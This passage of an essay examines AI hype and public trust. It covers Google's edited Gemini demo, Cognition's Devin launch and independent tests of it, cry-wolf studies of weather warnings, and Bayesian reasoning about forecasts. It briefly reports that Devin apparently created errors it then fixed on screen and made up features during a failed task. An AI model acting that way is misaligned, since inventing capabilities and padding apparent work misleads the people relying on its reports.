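| World map | Gemini invents a guessing game about countries | Typed the rules, with an example of a right and a wrong guess |

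Much of this comes from Google's own account, *How it’s Made*, published the same day by Chen (2023). Unlike the film, it includes the help Gemini needed. When Chen showed Gemini a photo of only a fist, it described "a person knocking on a wooden door". It recognised rock, paper, scissors when Chen showed all three hand positions together and hinted that this was a game. For the cup challenge, Chen first gave Gemini two worked examples of a swap, and admitted that it would not always answer correctly.

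Google did disclose what it had done, though not where most viewers would look. According to the law firm Kelley Drye, Google stated in an opening caption that sequences had been shortened. It put a fuller note about reduced delays beside a link in the video's description, which viewers had to expand to see the note.

Google vice president Sissie Hsiao defended the film as "completely real" in an onstage interview reported by Fortune (2023). Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's leaders, said that the prompts and outputs were all real and "shortened for brevity", and that the film illustrated what products built with Gemini could look like. The outputs were real, but the shortening misled viewers. Google cut the rules of the game from the map scene, so viewers credited Gemini with inventing the game. The Decoder's *Gemini co-lead Oriol Vinyals addresses criticism of Google Deepmind's staged multimodal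 demo* (2023) says that some Google employees also objected, one of them because the video made impressive results look too easy to get.

The Decoder found a similar problem in the test scores Google published. On MMLU, a benchmark of questions from many subjects, Google compared Gemini's best score, obtained with more elaborate prompting, with a GPT-4 score from the standard method. When both used the standard method, Gemini scored 2.7 percent worse. Both the comparison and the film hid the unexciting fact that Google had roughly caught up with OpenAI.

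In 2024 the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's self-regulator, asked whether Google's demonstration video accurately showed how Gemini responded to voice and video. Google agreed to remove the video from search results and keep it only beside the explanation of how it was made, according to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video* (2024). The division therefore never ruled on whether the video was misleading.

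Google later released much of what the film had pretended to show. Google's *5 ways to use Gemini Live with camera and screen sharing* describes a feature that lets people point a phone camera at something and talk about it with Gemini in real time. Android Authority (2025) reported in May that the feature was reaching more Android users, 17 months after the film. Viewers who recognized in 2023 that the video was misleading were right to conclude that Gemini couldn't yet hold a live conversation about what it saw, but they would have been wrong to conclude that Google had nothing, because Gemini could already interpret the pictures and lacked only live speech and video.

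### Devin, the "first AI software engineer"

Scott Wu (2024), in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, made the bolder claim that his startup, Cognition, had built an agent that could "plan and execute complex engineering tasks requiring thousands of decisions". Devin had its own code editor and web browser. Wu wrote that Cognition had tried it on real jobs from Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, "and it could do those too!"

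A month later, a programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs criticized the Upwork film in detail, 80 Level reported. The client had asked for instructions for running an existing program on a cloud server, but Cognition gave Devin only the first sentence of the request, and Devin wrote code instead. Devin had apparently created some of the errors it fixed on screen, since they were in files that the original program did not contain. The program's own instructions still worked with a one-line change, and the programmer finished the job in about half an hour, while timestamps in the film showed Devin working for hours and into the next day. The programmer used AI for coding himself and did not argue that Devin was useless. He objected that the film's description promised viewers they would see Devin get paid for doing work, which the film did not show.

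Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, had already responded to the suspicion of selective editing. According to LeadDev, he wrote that the examples weren't just cherry-picked and that Devin was "very impressive in practice". Collison had early access, which most critics lacked, but Wu's post lists him among Cognition's backers. Cognition left its claim about Upwork in the launch post, where it still appeared in June 2026.

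The most useful test came from three people at Answer.AI, a research company, who spent a month giving Devin their own work. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, by Husain, Flath and Whitaker, reports 14 failures, 3 successes and 3 unclear results in 20 tasks. In one success, Devin moved data from one online service to another in about an hour, with only a few minutes of human attention. In one failure, it spent more than a day trying to do something that a hosting service does not support, and made up features along the way. The time spent trying to rescue attempts like this frustrated the testers most. They also could not predict which tasks would work, since some that resembled their early successes failed.

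Three successes in 20 is 15 percent. Wu's launch post had reported that Devin resolved 13.86 percent of the problems it tried from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports and requests in open-source software. The close match is partly luck, because the tasks were different and 20 is too few to narrow the rate beyond a range of about 3 to 38 percent. Still, anyone who ignored the films and read the benchmark figure would have expected Devin to fail about six times in seven, which is close to what the testers found. The figure was also a real advance over the best earlier system, which had resolved 1.96 percent without help and 4.80 percent when people told it which files to change.

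Devin then improved, partly because the models it runs on did. Anthropic, which supplies one of them, advertises that Devin's weekly count of merged changes rose either to or by 3.5 times its earlier level after Cognition adopted a newer Claude model. This is marketing, and the count doesn't measure how large or useful the changes were. Product Hunt's *Devin by Cognition* lists a version for programmers' own terminals in April 2026 and a desktop version in June. Between those releases, Wu told an interviewer that Devin was writing much of Cognition's own code, according to AI Directory's summary. He also said that Devin was meant to help programmers do more work and should not replace them.

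## Whether exaggerated claims erode trust in later ones

Most of the evidence on the cry-wolf effect comes from weather warnings. Forecasters issue many warnings and record what happens after each one, so researchers can calculate a false alarm ratio, the share of warnings not followed by the event. For American tornado warnings, it is about three in four. Nobody keeps such complete records of promises about AI.

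In some of the early laboratory work, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened people with painful shocks and then cancelled them, and he found that each false alarm made the warning system seem less trustworthy, according to Nautilus. Later researchers asked whether people would also ignore warnings that were still worth following.

### Experiments on frost and extreme seasons

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had 354 psychology students act as a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a day, and leaving them unsalted when it froze brought a $5,000 penalty. The students saw forecasts based on real weather records, and some also got advice from a decision aid on whether to salt. The researchers varied how often that advice was a false alarm.

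One group received 45 recommendations to salt roads, of which 29 were false alarms (64 percent). Another received 56, of which 38 were false alarms (68 percent). Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that the second group trusted and followed the advice less, and earned less money. LeClerc and Joslyn described the effect as moderate.

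The arithmetic of the game helps explain how a rise of only four percentage points could have an effect. Salting costs $1,000 and the penalty for not salting before a frost is $5,000, so salting pays whenever the chance of frost is above 20 percent. Frost followed 36 percent of the recommendations in the first group and 32 percent in the second, so both groups would have done well to follow the advice. However, the second group received eleven more recommendations than the first. If the weather was the same for both, only two of those eleven were right, or 18 percent, just below the level at which salting pays. The students could not tell these poor recommendations from the good ones. If the poor ones made them wary, they would have ignored some good ones too and paid the penalty.

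LeClerc and Joslyn found that lowering the false alarm rate slightly had no significant effect, and that a very low rate led to worse decisions. An adviser who rarely raises a false alarm has to give no warning on doubtful nights, some of which turn out to be freezing.

Telling the students the probability of frost made them more likely to follow the advice and improved their decisions, and it helped more than reducing false alarms did. Someone told there is a 30 percent chance of frost expects most such nights to be frost-free, and has no reason to feel misled when one is. Boosters seldom give probabilities with their promises, and Amodei's "70 or 80 percent" is one of the few exceptions.

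Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, ran a longer test with members of the British public. In each of ten rounds, participants received 500 points, read a forecast giving the chance of an extreme season, and decided how many points to spend on protection. For the first nine rounds, the researchers randomly assigned people to forecasts of different quality. About 28 percent of the warnings were false in the accurate version, and about 57 percent in the version prone to false alarms. Everyone received accurate forecasts in the tenth round, so any remaining difference between the groups had to come from the earlier rounds.

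People who had been through many false alarms offered less for protection when they received a warning. The effect was fairly small, and they still paid more when the forecast gave a higher probability.

A third group received forecasts that often failed to warn of an extreme season. These people later paid more for protection whether or not they received a warning. By the design of the experiment, about four in five of the few warnings they had seen were false, the highest false alarm ratio of any group. Being caught without protection apparently affected them more than a few false alarms did.

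*Weathering Climate Change* (Surendra, Cole and Harigaya, 2025) found that farmers in an experiment imitating real farming decisions also considered a forecast less accurate after false alarms. These experiments show that false alarms can reduce trust or compliance when people see how each warning turns out.

### Tornado warnings

Evidence from real storms is much less consistent. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that, other things being equal, American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 killed and injured more people in areas with higher false alarm ratios. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio, a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12 to 29 percent more deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries.

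The cry-wolf effect may have caused those deaths, but Simmons and Sutter had casualty figures and no record of what people did when they heard the warning. Areas with many false alarms might also differ in ways the analysis missed, such as how easily people can reach a sturdy shelter.

*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports on 804 telephone interviews with households, each held within about a month of one of 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have done anything in response to the event. For every ten-percentage-point increase in the ratio, the odds of acting fell by about 18 percent. If 80 percent of people acted in one county, for example, about 77 percent would act in a county whose ratio was ten points higher. The odds of taking shelter fell more steeply.

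These people didn't seem to know that their warnings were unreliable. Almost two-thirds rated the frequency of false alarms at one or two out of ten, though in most of the areas more than half of the warnings were false. Neither the actual share of false alarms nor the number of tornadoes in the county predicted the rating once the researchers allowed for other factors, and the rating did not predict what people did.

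Trainor and colleagues urged "significant caution", with good reason. Only 11 percent of the households they tried gave an interview. Everyone in a county shared the same false alarm ratio, so the 804 interviews provided only 17 ratios to compare, and any other difference between those counties could have affected the result. The ratio also included the year of the event itself, so a county where the latest warning had just proved false would have a higher ratio, and its residents might have done less simply because no tornado appeared.

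Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no loss of response to tornado warnings from false alarms in four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. On average, respondents thought that 39 percent of the warnings in their area were false, when the real figure was about 88 percent. The real rate was unrelated to the perceived one, as in the telephone survey, but here the real rate also did not predict whether people had taken action.

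Lim and colleagues did not detect an effect, and their result conflicts with the telephone survey's. A calculation from their published figures shows that their data are compatible with a fall in the odds of at most about 6 percent for every ten points on the ratio, a third of the fall the telephone survey found.

Respondents who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to report taking action, probably because people who take warnings seriously also notice more of them, including the false ones. When asked how a false alarm would affect them, 58 percent said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, and 44 percent said they would be more critical of future warnings. Some must have given both answers, which is reasonable.

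### Why the results conflict

Researchers disagree about what the salting experiment showed. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues cite it as evidence for the cry-wolf effect, while Lim and colleagues cite it as evidence against. The results partly support both readings, because more false alarms reduced compliance but slightly fewer did not increase it.

The larger conflict, between the experiments and the tornado surveys, probably has a lot to do with whether people find out that a forecast was wrong. A student in the salting game learns after every decision whether the temperature fell below freezing. A family that shelters in a bathroom may never learn whether a tornado touched down five miles away, and the National Weather Service does not tell the public afterwards that a warning was false. People also mean different things by "false alarm". In Trainor and colleagues' survey, 41 percent described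 it as a reasonable warning that did not come true, 35 percent as a warning given without good cause, and a few said there was no such thing.

Hembach-Stunden and colleagues also point out that forecast accuracy depends on where people live, which is correlated with income, danger and attitudes to risk. Surveys can adjust for some of these differences, but only random assignment deals with all of them. The surveys also relied on memory. Trainor and colleagues asked about an event within the past few weeks, whereas Lim and colleagues asked about a tornado that could have been much longer ago.

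The effect of false alarms also depends on the kind of alarm. In Carnation, a small town in Washington State below a large dam, the evacuation siren went off by mistake eight times in four years. Nautilus reports that the mayor drove up to the evacuation site each time and found nobody coming. One resident said she would now wait to learn whether an alarm was real. Yet the director of the town's senior centre said the false alarms had left it better prepared. The dam had never failed, so every alarm residents had heard was false, and they learned this each time. People in tornado country, by contrast, have usually heard of a warning that came true.

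The randomised experiments are the better evidence on whether false alarms cause people to respond less, and they suggest a modest effect. They provide little evidence about the size of the effect among people who do not keep count of false alarms.

### One exaggerated story at a time

Writers on science often assert that hype reduces trust. Science Media Centre Spain's *How to spot hype in a scientific field*, for instance, says that exaggeration "erodes public trust". On this view, each exaggerated claim leaves the public with less trust.

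*The hype effect* describes the most direct test involving AI. In it, 622 Americans each watched one of ten randomly assigned video segments about self-driving cars or finance. The videos differed in how strongly they exaggerated, whether they described good or bad outcomes, and their apparent source. Neither the amount of hype nor the kind of outcome had much direct effect on how credible viewers found the scientists. Anxious viewers gave lower ratings to scientists, journalists and news sources.

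That is evidence against the idea that a single exaggerated story does much damage to trust in scientists. It is weak evidence about hype in general, because each person saw only one video and never found out whether its claims came true. The study therefore didn't test whether people lose trust after learning that a claim was false, as the villagers do in the fable.

Other experiments suggest that the effect on trust depends on the kind of exaggeration. In *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists*, Koetke, Schumann and colleagues ran five studies with 2,034 people. In one, 317 people read about an invented scientist researching treatments for long Covid. In one version, a colleague said she was "not afraid to assert what she knows", and in another that she was "not afraid to admit when she doesn't yet know something". A third version included no such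 description.

Readers gave the scientist an average trust rating of 6.17 in the plain version, 5.62 when she seemed sure of herself and 6.43 when she seemed humble, though the gain from humility could be due to chance. They also believed her research less when she seemed sure of herself. A booster who always sounds certain may therefore lose some trust before any promise has failed. However, these readers were told outright that the scientist was overconfident, which is a stronger hint than most audiences get, and a real booster may have something impressive to show them.

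Impressive claims can raise trust. Pfänder, de Rouilhan and Mercier (2025), in *Trusting but forgetting impressive science*, gave British participants short texts about archaeology and insect research. Some texts simply described the field, while others included surprising findings, such as that archaeologists can tell from teeth tens of thousands of years old at what age a person stopped drinking their mother's milk. In the first experiment, with 99 people, readers of the impressive texts were more inclined to say the text had raised their opinion of the scientists' competence (3.76 against 3.26 on a five-point scale), and they also trusted the field more.

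In the second experiment, readers formed this good impression even though they forgot much of what had caused it. Pfänder and colleagues think that people trust science largely because findings once impressed them, and that the impression outlasts the details. They tested memory right after the reading, so the experiment doesn't show how long the impression lasts. The findings that people read were also true. But if promises about AI work in a similar way, some people will keep admiring a company after forgetting what it promised, and won't notice when it misses a deadline.

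The wording of a claim may affect trust less than critics fear. *Using Normative Language When Describing Scientific Findings* reports a randomised trial in which some readers saw research findings with added statements about what people ought to do. Their average trust in science and scientists was 3.72, the same as in the group that saw the findings alone.

### Stories about failure

A missed promise is more like a news story about failure than an exaggerated one. The Annenberg Public Policy Center describes an experiment from early 2019 in which 4,497 American adults each read about one of five topics: a scientific discovery, a retracted finding, science being "in crisis", scientists trying to fix such problems, or baseball.

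Stories about problems lowered trust in scientists, and stories of crisis lowered it most. The researchers called the effects small, and support for science funding did not change. This counts against the idea that disappointed citizens will bring on an AI winter, though the people who cut AI budgets in the past were officials and executives, who may react differently.

Among people who trusted science, those who thought the problem stories were typical were more likely to believe that science corrects itself. Among people with little trust in science, those who thought so were less likely to believe it. Readers could easily split the same way over a list of missed AI deadlines, which admirers of the industry might take as a sign of ambition and critics as a sign of deceit.

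One exaggerated story seems to barely affect scientists' reputations, while reports of failure harm them slightly and visible overconfidence harms them more. On this evidence, the claim that hype erodes public trust is too simple. But none of the experiments followed people through years of promises, so a slow loss of trust remains possible.

### Why Americans distrust AI scientists

If the industry's record had destroyed its credibility, we would expect AI scientists to have a poor reputation, and they do. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, analysed nationally representative surveys by the Annenberg centre in which respondents rated AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general on thirteen items. On the scale below, 5 is the most favourable answer.

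| Opinion of | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthiness | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Avoiding unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Not cutting corners | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.12 |
| Benefit to the respondent | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |

Broken promises do not explain the details very well. AI scientists scored fairly high on competence. They trailed other scientists more than twice as far on trustworthiness as on competence, and their lowest score was for unintended consequences. People who worry about what AI will do to the world presumably think it can do quite a lot. They might distrust every statement from an AI laboratory and still expect the technology to keep improving.

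The surveys had no questions about promises, so they can't rule out that missed promises contributed. Their questions were also about scientists, whereas most of the well-known dates predicted for driverless cars and AGI came from company heads, whom the public may judge differently. Opinions of AI scientists did not change significantly between February 2024 and February 2025, although many more promises about AI appeared in that year.

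### How much hype reached newspaper readers

People can only lose trust over promises they hear about, and most hear about them through the media. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) looked for hype and disappointment in 208 articles about AI published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. Most articles contained neither hype nor talk of disappointed expectations, but disappointment was more common than hype.

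More than half of the articles mentioned shortcomings of AI, such as clumsiness and mistakes. One presented IBM's Watson, once a symbol of AI's promise, as a "sobering example" of hype and hubris. When grand claims appeared, they usually took up a sentence or two and came from people in the industry.

The tone varied greatly with whom the journalists quoted. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product, 71 percent were mainly positive, compared with 12 percent of those that quoted nobody with a stake. These figures don't prove that the sources changed the tone, since a reporter who is already impressed may not look for a critic. The *Wall Street Journal* published more than twice as many positive articles as negative ones, while the *Washington Post* was mostly negative, so a reader's impression of how much the industry promises may depend on which newspaper they read.

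The period ended five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Coverage in the three papers had been falling since 2019, and a few commentators were suggesting that AI might be entering a winter. Despite a year of fairly disappointed reporting, the same papers covered AI much more in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. More coverage doesn't show that people believed the claims, but it would be surprising if the audience had stopped listening.

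### What does not carry over from storms to AI

People who heed a storm warning may leave home or spend money on salt, and if the storm never comes, they have done so for nothing. Promises about AI mostly require no action from the public. Somebody who read in 2016 that driverless cars would arrive by 2021 lost nothing when they didn't, and had little reason to remember the date. That should make the cry-wolf effect weaker for the general public. But people can also easily stop believing these promises, since a reader who wrongly dismisses an AI breakthrough faces no immediate penalty.

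The comparison works better for people who spent money on AI. An investor in a failed robotaxi company, or a manager who bought software that never worked, is much like the students who salted the roads needlessly. Warnings that AI could wipe out humanity are also closer to storm warnings, because acting on them would require governments to take expensive precautions.

A false alarm also feels different from a broken promise. Lim and colleagues found that relief and gratitude rose sharply when a predicted tornado did not come, while anger hardly changed. People have less reason to feel grateful when a promised cure or self-driving car fails to appear. Disappointment might damage trust more than relief does, in which case the weather studies would underestimate how much exaggerated claims about AI erode trust.

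The outcomes are also much less clear. It is easy to check whether a road froze overnight, but a promise of AGI can take years to come due, and people may still disagree about whether it was kept. Most people are probably as badly informed about the record of AI promises as residents of the Southeast are about their tornado warnings. Someone who reads an article listing ten failed predictions is more like a participant in the experiments, who sees one outcome after another. The list may therefore affect trust more than the failures did when they happened, and its effect will depend on who chose the predictions.

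Even a strong cry-wolf effect would not be enough to make people believe that AI will stall. Someone who stops believing tornado warnings does not conclude that tornadoes no longer happen. The British experiment offers a little evidence for this. People who had seen many false alarms paid less than others for protection when a warning came, but no less when there was no warning. If they had decided that extreme seasons were rare, they should have cut their spending in both cases. They seem to have lost some faith in the warnings without changing their view of how common extreme seasons were. However, the forecast also gave them a probability each time, and people who read about AI usually have nothing comparable.

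### An experiment on missed AI promises

None of these studies exposed people to a series of missed AI promises and then measured whether they believed in a plateau. The British design would be a good basis for such a study.

Participants would follow an invented company for ten rounds, each representing a year. Each round, they would all see the same independent test score for its AI system, rising four points a year from 20 to 56. The researchers would randomly assign people to one of three versions, in which the company promised a gain of 20 points every year, a gain of three points every year, or nothing.

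After the tenth round, participants would predict the score five years later, earning more money the closer their prediction was. They would also rate how much they trusted the company. All three versions would show the same record of progress, so no group would have more reason than the others to expect a plateau. If people who had seen the large promises fail predicted lower scores, the broken promises would have made stagnation more believable than the evidence warranted.

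The trust ratings would help to show why predictions fell, if they did. The four-link explanation requires trust in the company to fall as well. If trust stayed the same, Karpf's explanation that large promises make a steady gain look like a failure would be more plausible.

In the last step, half of the participants in each version would hear the company announce a sudden jump of 15 points, and the other half would hear it from the independent tester. It would be reasonable to doubt the company after ten missed promises, but doubting the tester, who had been right every year, would mean that distrust had spread from the company to the tester.

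This experiment would need about 2,400 people, almost four times as many as watched the videos about AI hype. Combining three versions with two announcements makes six groups, and each needs about 400 people to give researchers an 80 percent chance of detecting a small difference between two groups (a fifth of a standard deviation). The researchers could then ask the same people again a month later, and repeat the experiment with real companies that participants would already have opinions about.

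## What a missed promise does and does not show about future progress

An experiment like this would show what people conclude from missed promises, but not what they should conclude, much of which we can work out using probability theory.

### How far to discount a source

Suppose a company announces that its AI can now repair faults in large programs without help. Before the announcement, a listener thought there was a 30 percent chance that the system could do this. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the new estimate:

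posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds after it. A 30 percent chance means odds of 3 to 7, or about 0.43. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A reliable company might announce an ability 90 percent of the time when it has the ability and 10 percent when it doesn't, which gives a ratio of 9. Multiplying the prior odds of 3 to 7 by 9 gives posterior odds of about 3.86 to 1, or a 79 percent chance.

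The table does the same for other kinds of company. Its last column adds a test by outsiders, which a system passes 95 percent of the time if it has the ability and 2 percent of the time if it doesn't. All the figures are invented.

| Kind of company | Announces if true | Announces if false | Likelihood ratio | Chance after the announcement | Chance after a passed test too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
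| Reliable | 90% | 10% | 9 | 79% | 99% |
| Habitual exaggerator | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 39% | 97% |
| Announces regardless | 90% | 90% | 1 | 30% | 95% |
| Announces more often when wrong | 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 18% | 91% |

If a company would say the same thing either way, its statement leaves the listener's estimate at 30 percent. Distrust can cancel the effect of an announcement, but it does not make the opposite claim more likely. To go below 30 percent, the listener needs other evidence or a reason to put the company in the last row.

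Confidence can still fall a long way. Someone who mistook the exaggerating company for a reliable one was 79 percent confident, and should drop to 39 percent on learning that it exaggerates. This person has only given up confidence that the evidence never justified, though an onlooker may see it as a loss of faith in AI.

One or two misses justify most of that drop. Suppose the listener at first thinks the company is equally likely to be reliable or an exaggerator. An exaggerator is six times as likely to make a false announcement, so one false announcement raises the chance that the company is an exaggerator from 50 to 86 percent, and a second raises it to 97 percent. If the listener also gives a new claim a 30 percent chance before the company announces it, the announcement raises that to 52 percent when there have been no misses, 42 percent after one miss, and 40 percent after two. Further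 misses hardly matter, because the figure would be 39 percent even if the listener were certain that the company was an exaggerator.

Claims from several boosters are also stronger evidence when the boosters form their opinions separately. Five exaggerators who did so would together raise a listener's estimate from 30 percent to 76 percent. If four of them were repeating the fifth, all five would count as one source, and the estimate should rise only to 39 percent.

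Passing the independent test makes the announcements mostly unimportant. The pass has a likelihood ratio of 47.5, which raises the probability that the system has the ability from 30 percent to 95 percent without any announcement, and to 91 percent even when the announcement comes from the company whose announcements count against it. These results depend almost entirely on the 2 percent chance that a system without the ability would pass. If the company had chosen the problems, or the system had seen the answers in training, that chance might be 30 percent, and a pass would raise the original 30 percent probability only to 58 percent.

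### Reversing a bad source

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and reasoning, uses the slogan "Reversed stupidity is not intelligence" to warn against believing the opposite of what a bad source says. He defended it in a 2011 Cato Unbound exchange about political psychology. Many embarrassing people believe in flying saucers, he wrote, but this is evidence against aliens only if aliens would suppress flying-saucer cults, because the cults would then be more common in a world without aliens.

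The last row of the table shows the equivalent case for AI. A company with a working product might stay quiet and rely on its customers to recommend it, while a struggling rival makes announcements to keep its investors. If so, an announcement lowers the chance from 30 percent to 18, and silence raises it to 43. Critics who treat hype as a sign of failure are assuming something like this. They may be right about particular companies, but the assumption describes the industry poorly, since OpenAI and Anthropic have made some of the boldest promises and also built some of the strongest systems.

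Yudkowsky also argued that it is very hard to be reliably wrong. A friend who gave the wrong answer to 99 percent of yes-or-no questions would be extremely useful, because you could reverse every answer. But the friend would need to gather and process as much evidence as someone who was right 99 percent of the time.

Predicting the opposite of what an unreliable forecaster says works for questions that could easily go either way, but much less well for promises with dates. Someone who predicts a different lottery number every week will be wrong almost every time, without knowing anything. Someone who says every January that AGI will arrive that year can be wrong for decades, because it was never very likely in any single year. A critic who says the opposite every January will have an excellent record because of those low odds, without having learned anything from the booster's mistakes.

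People often argue against boosters by pointing to their motives, but Yudkowsky advises refuting their arguments instead. If a company exaggerates to attract investors, it would make the announcement whether or not it was true. Showing this returns the listener's estimate to the 30 percent it was before the announcement, but does not show that the system fails.

Yudkowsky suggests why people go further anyway. Most people are uncomfortable publicly agreeing with a belief held by low-status people, because it associates them with those people. Someone who has laughed at a booster's failed dates might hesitate to call a new system impressive for the same reason. He offers no data, but this is a plausible way for distrust to turn into belief in a plateau without any reasoning about AI.

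### What the empty years show

Pessimists have a better argument than distrust. When people try for years to build something and keep failing, the problem is probably hard.

A simple model shows how much this should count. Suppose a breakthrough is equally likely to arrive at any time, but nobody knows how likely. If it arrives at a rate of *r* per year, the chance of *t* years without it is e^(−*rt*). Averaging this over a standard spread of possible rates (a gamma distribution) gives (*b*/(*b* + *t*))^*a*. Here *a* and *b* describe the initial guess, which is worth about as much as having seen *a* similar breakthroughs in *b* years. After *t* empty years, the chance that the breakthrough comes within the next *s* years is

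P = 1 − ((*b* + *t*)/(*b* + *t* + *s*))^*a*

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 10, the results are:

| Empty years so far | Chance in the next five years | Further wait for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 10 years |
| 10 | 20% | 20 years |
| 20 | 14% | 30 years |
| 30 | 11% | 40 years |

Ten years without success should therefore cut the chance of success in the next five years from 33 percent to 20 percent. Forecasters who keep moving their dates back are not necessarily foolish or dishonest, because an honest forecaster using this model would predict year 10 at the start, year 30 after ten years without success, and year 50 after twenty.

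The estimated chance of a breakthrough should fall gradually as years pass without one. Suppose the chance that it arrives by the end of year five is initially 33 percent. If it doesn't arrive in the first year, which has a 91 percent probability, the chance falls to 27 percent. If it does arrive, the chance rises to 100 percent. *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains the general rule that a probable, small change of mind in one direction has to balance an improbable, large one in the other. Somebody who became slightly more sceptical every year was reasoning well, as long as they were ready to reverse their opinion at once if the breakthrough came.

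A year without a breakthrough counts the same in the formula whether or not somebody had promised one. This weakens any argument from broken promises to a plateau. If boosters know nothing, their missed promises add no evidence beyond the empty years themselves. If they do know something, their optimism was weak evidence that the problem could be solved, so the listener should be, if anything, slightly more hopeful than the empty years alone would justify.

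A pessimist can reply that promises attract money and talent. A problem still unsolved after ten years of well-funded work is probably harder than one nobody has worked on in that time. On this view, it would be fairer to count effort instead of years, and a long run of expensive failures would then lower the estimate faster than the table shows.

The formula also assumes that the breakthrough will come eventually. Someone who doubts this can add a chance that the goal is impossible. If that chance starts at 20 percent, it rises to 33 percent after ten years without a breakthrough and 50 percent after thirty. Years without success are therefore real evidence that the breakthrough will never come, but that evidence builds up over decades.

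Neither version supports the claim that progress has stopped, because both consider only whether the goal has been reached. Suppose a system makes mistakes 40 percent of the time, its error rate halves every three years, and nobody will use it until the rate falls to 2 percent. Reaching 2 percent takes about thirteen years, and anyone who looks only at the goal will see no progress in that time, though the system improves at the same pace throughout. Finding out whether progress has stopped requires measuring the error rate over time.

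### Speech recognition

The wait of nearly thirty years for natural conversation with computers is a good test of this model. If the clock starts in 1995, the model puts the chance of arrival within five years at 33 percent in 1995, 20 percent in 2005 and about 12 percent in 2020. Its estimate was therefore lowest just before the technology arrived. That alone is no reason to reject the model, since someone who bet every five years that the technology would not arrive in the next five would have won nearly every bet.

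The model's main weakness is that it treats all years alike, whatever methods researchers were using. Failures with the methods of the 1990s were poor evidence about how long later methods would take to succeed. Anyone who noticed the new methods by 2020 had reason to set aside the earlier failures, at least in part. Setting them all aside would have returned the five-year chance to 33 percent.

Pieraccini expects something similar to happen again, with large language models maturing and eventually giving way to other kinds of models that solve many of their problems. Even if he is right that large language models will level off, AI as a whole could keep improving.

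### Always fifteen to twenty-five years away

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), the best-known study of AI forecasts, used a collection of 257 predictions going back to the 1950s. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities, most often 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Recent forecasts looked much like the ones that had already failed. The study found no evidence for the old joke that forecasters expect AI just before their own deaths.

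A forecast that AI is about twenty years away, repeated whatever the year, contains no information about when AI will arrive. The right response is to ignore it, as one would ignore a company that makes announcements regardless of the facts. Concluding that AI will never come would mean treating an uninformative source as evidence for the opposite of what it claims.

Forecasters can keep predicting that AI is the same number of years away without reasoning badly. If everyone knew that AI had a one-in-thirty chance of arriving each year, there would always be an even chance of it arriving within about twenty years, until it arrived. But nobody knew the rate, so forecasters should have lengthened their estimates as years passed without AI, unless they saw enough progress to offset those years.

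Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from everyone else's, but this finding came from a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for whether the forecast relied on expert authority, and several people, including I. J. Good, were on both sides of the comparison. Both authors accepted the correction, and Armstrong produced new figures.

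| Who made the forecast | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong warned that the data were extremely sparse, but thought that every group except "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years away. People who had chosen to work on AGI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in that period. This is unsurprising, since few people devote a career to something they expect to be a century away. Muehlhauser found that collections like this also contain too many forecasts from a few groups. Someone who discounts "the experts" because of these forecasts is therefore mostly discounting enthusiasts.

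*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, a later paper by Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), repeats the mistaken finding, but its case studies do not depend on it. One compares the proposal for McCarthy's summer workshop at Dartmouth College with Dreyfus's criticism of the field. They wrote that the founders should have been much more reliable than the outsider by all reasonable measures, but that the reverse was true. So a listener can't determine a source's likelihood ratio from its credentials. For another case study, volunteers checked the predictions of Ray Kurzweil, one of AI's most prominent boosters. The predictions did surprisingly well, but Kurzweil's own assessment of them was very inaccurate. That is a reason to take a booster's forecasts more seriously than the booster's own assessment of them.

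Armstrong and colleagues also discuss the "outside view", in which a forecaster groups similar cases and expects the next one to follow the same pattern. They complain that people rarely justify the grouping. Predicting a plateau from broken promises has this problem. A company's past deadlines are a reasonable guide to whether it will meet its next one, but AI's improvement in earlier years is a better guide to whether it will improve next year.

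### The rule that nothing ever changes

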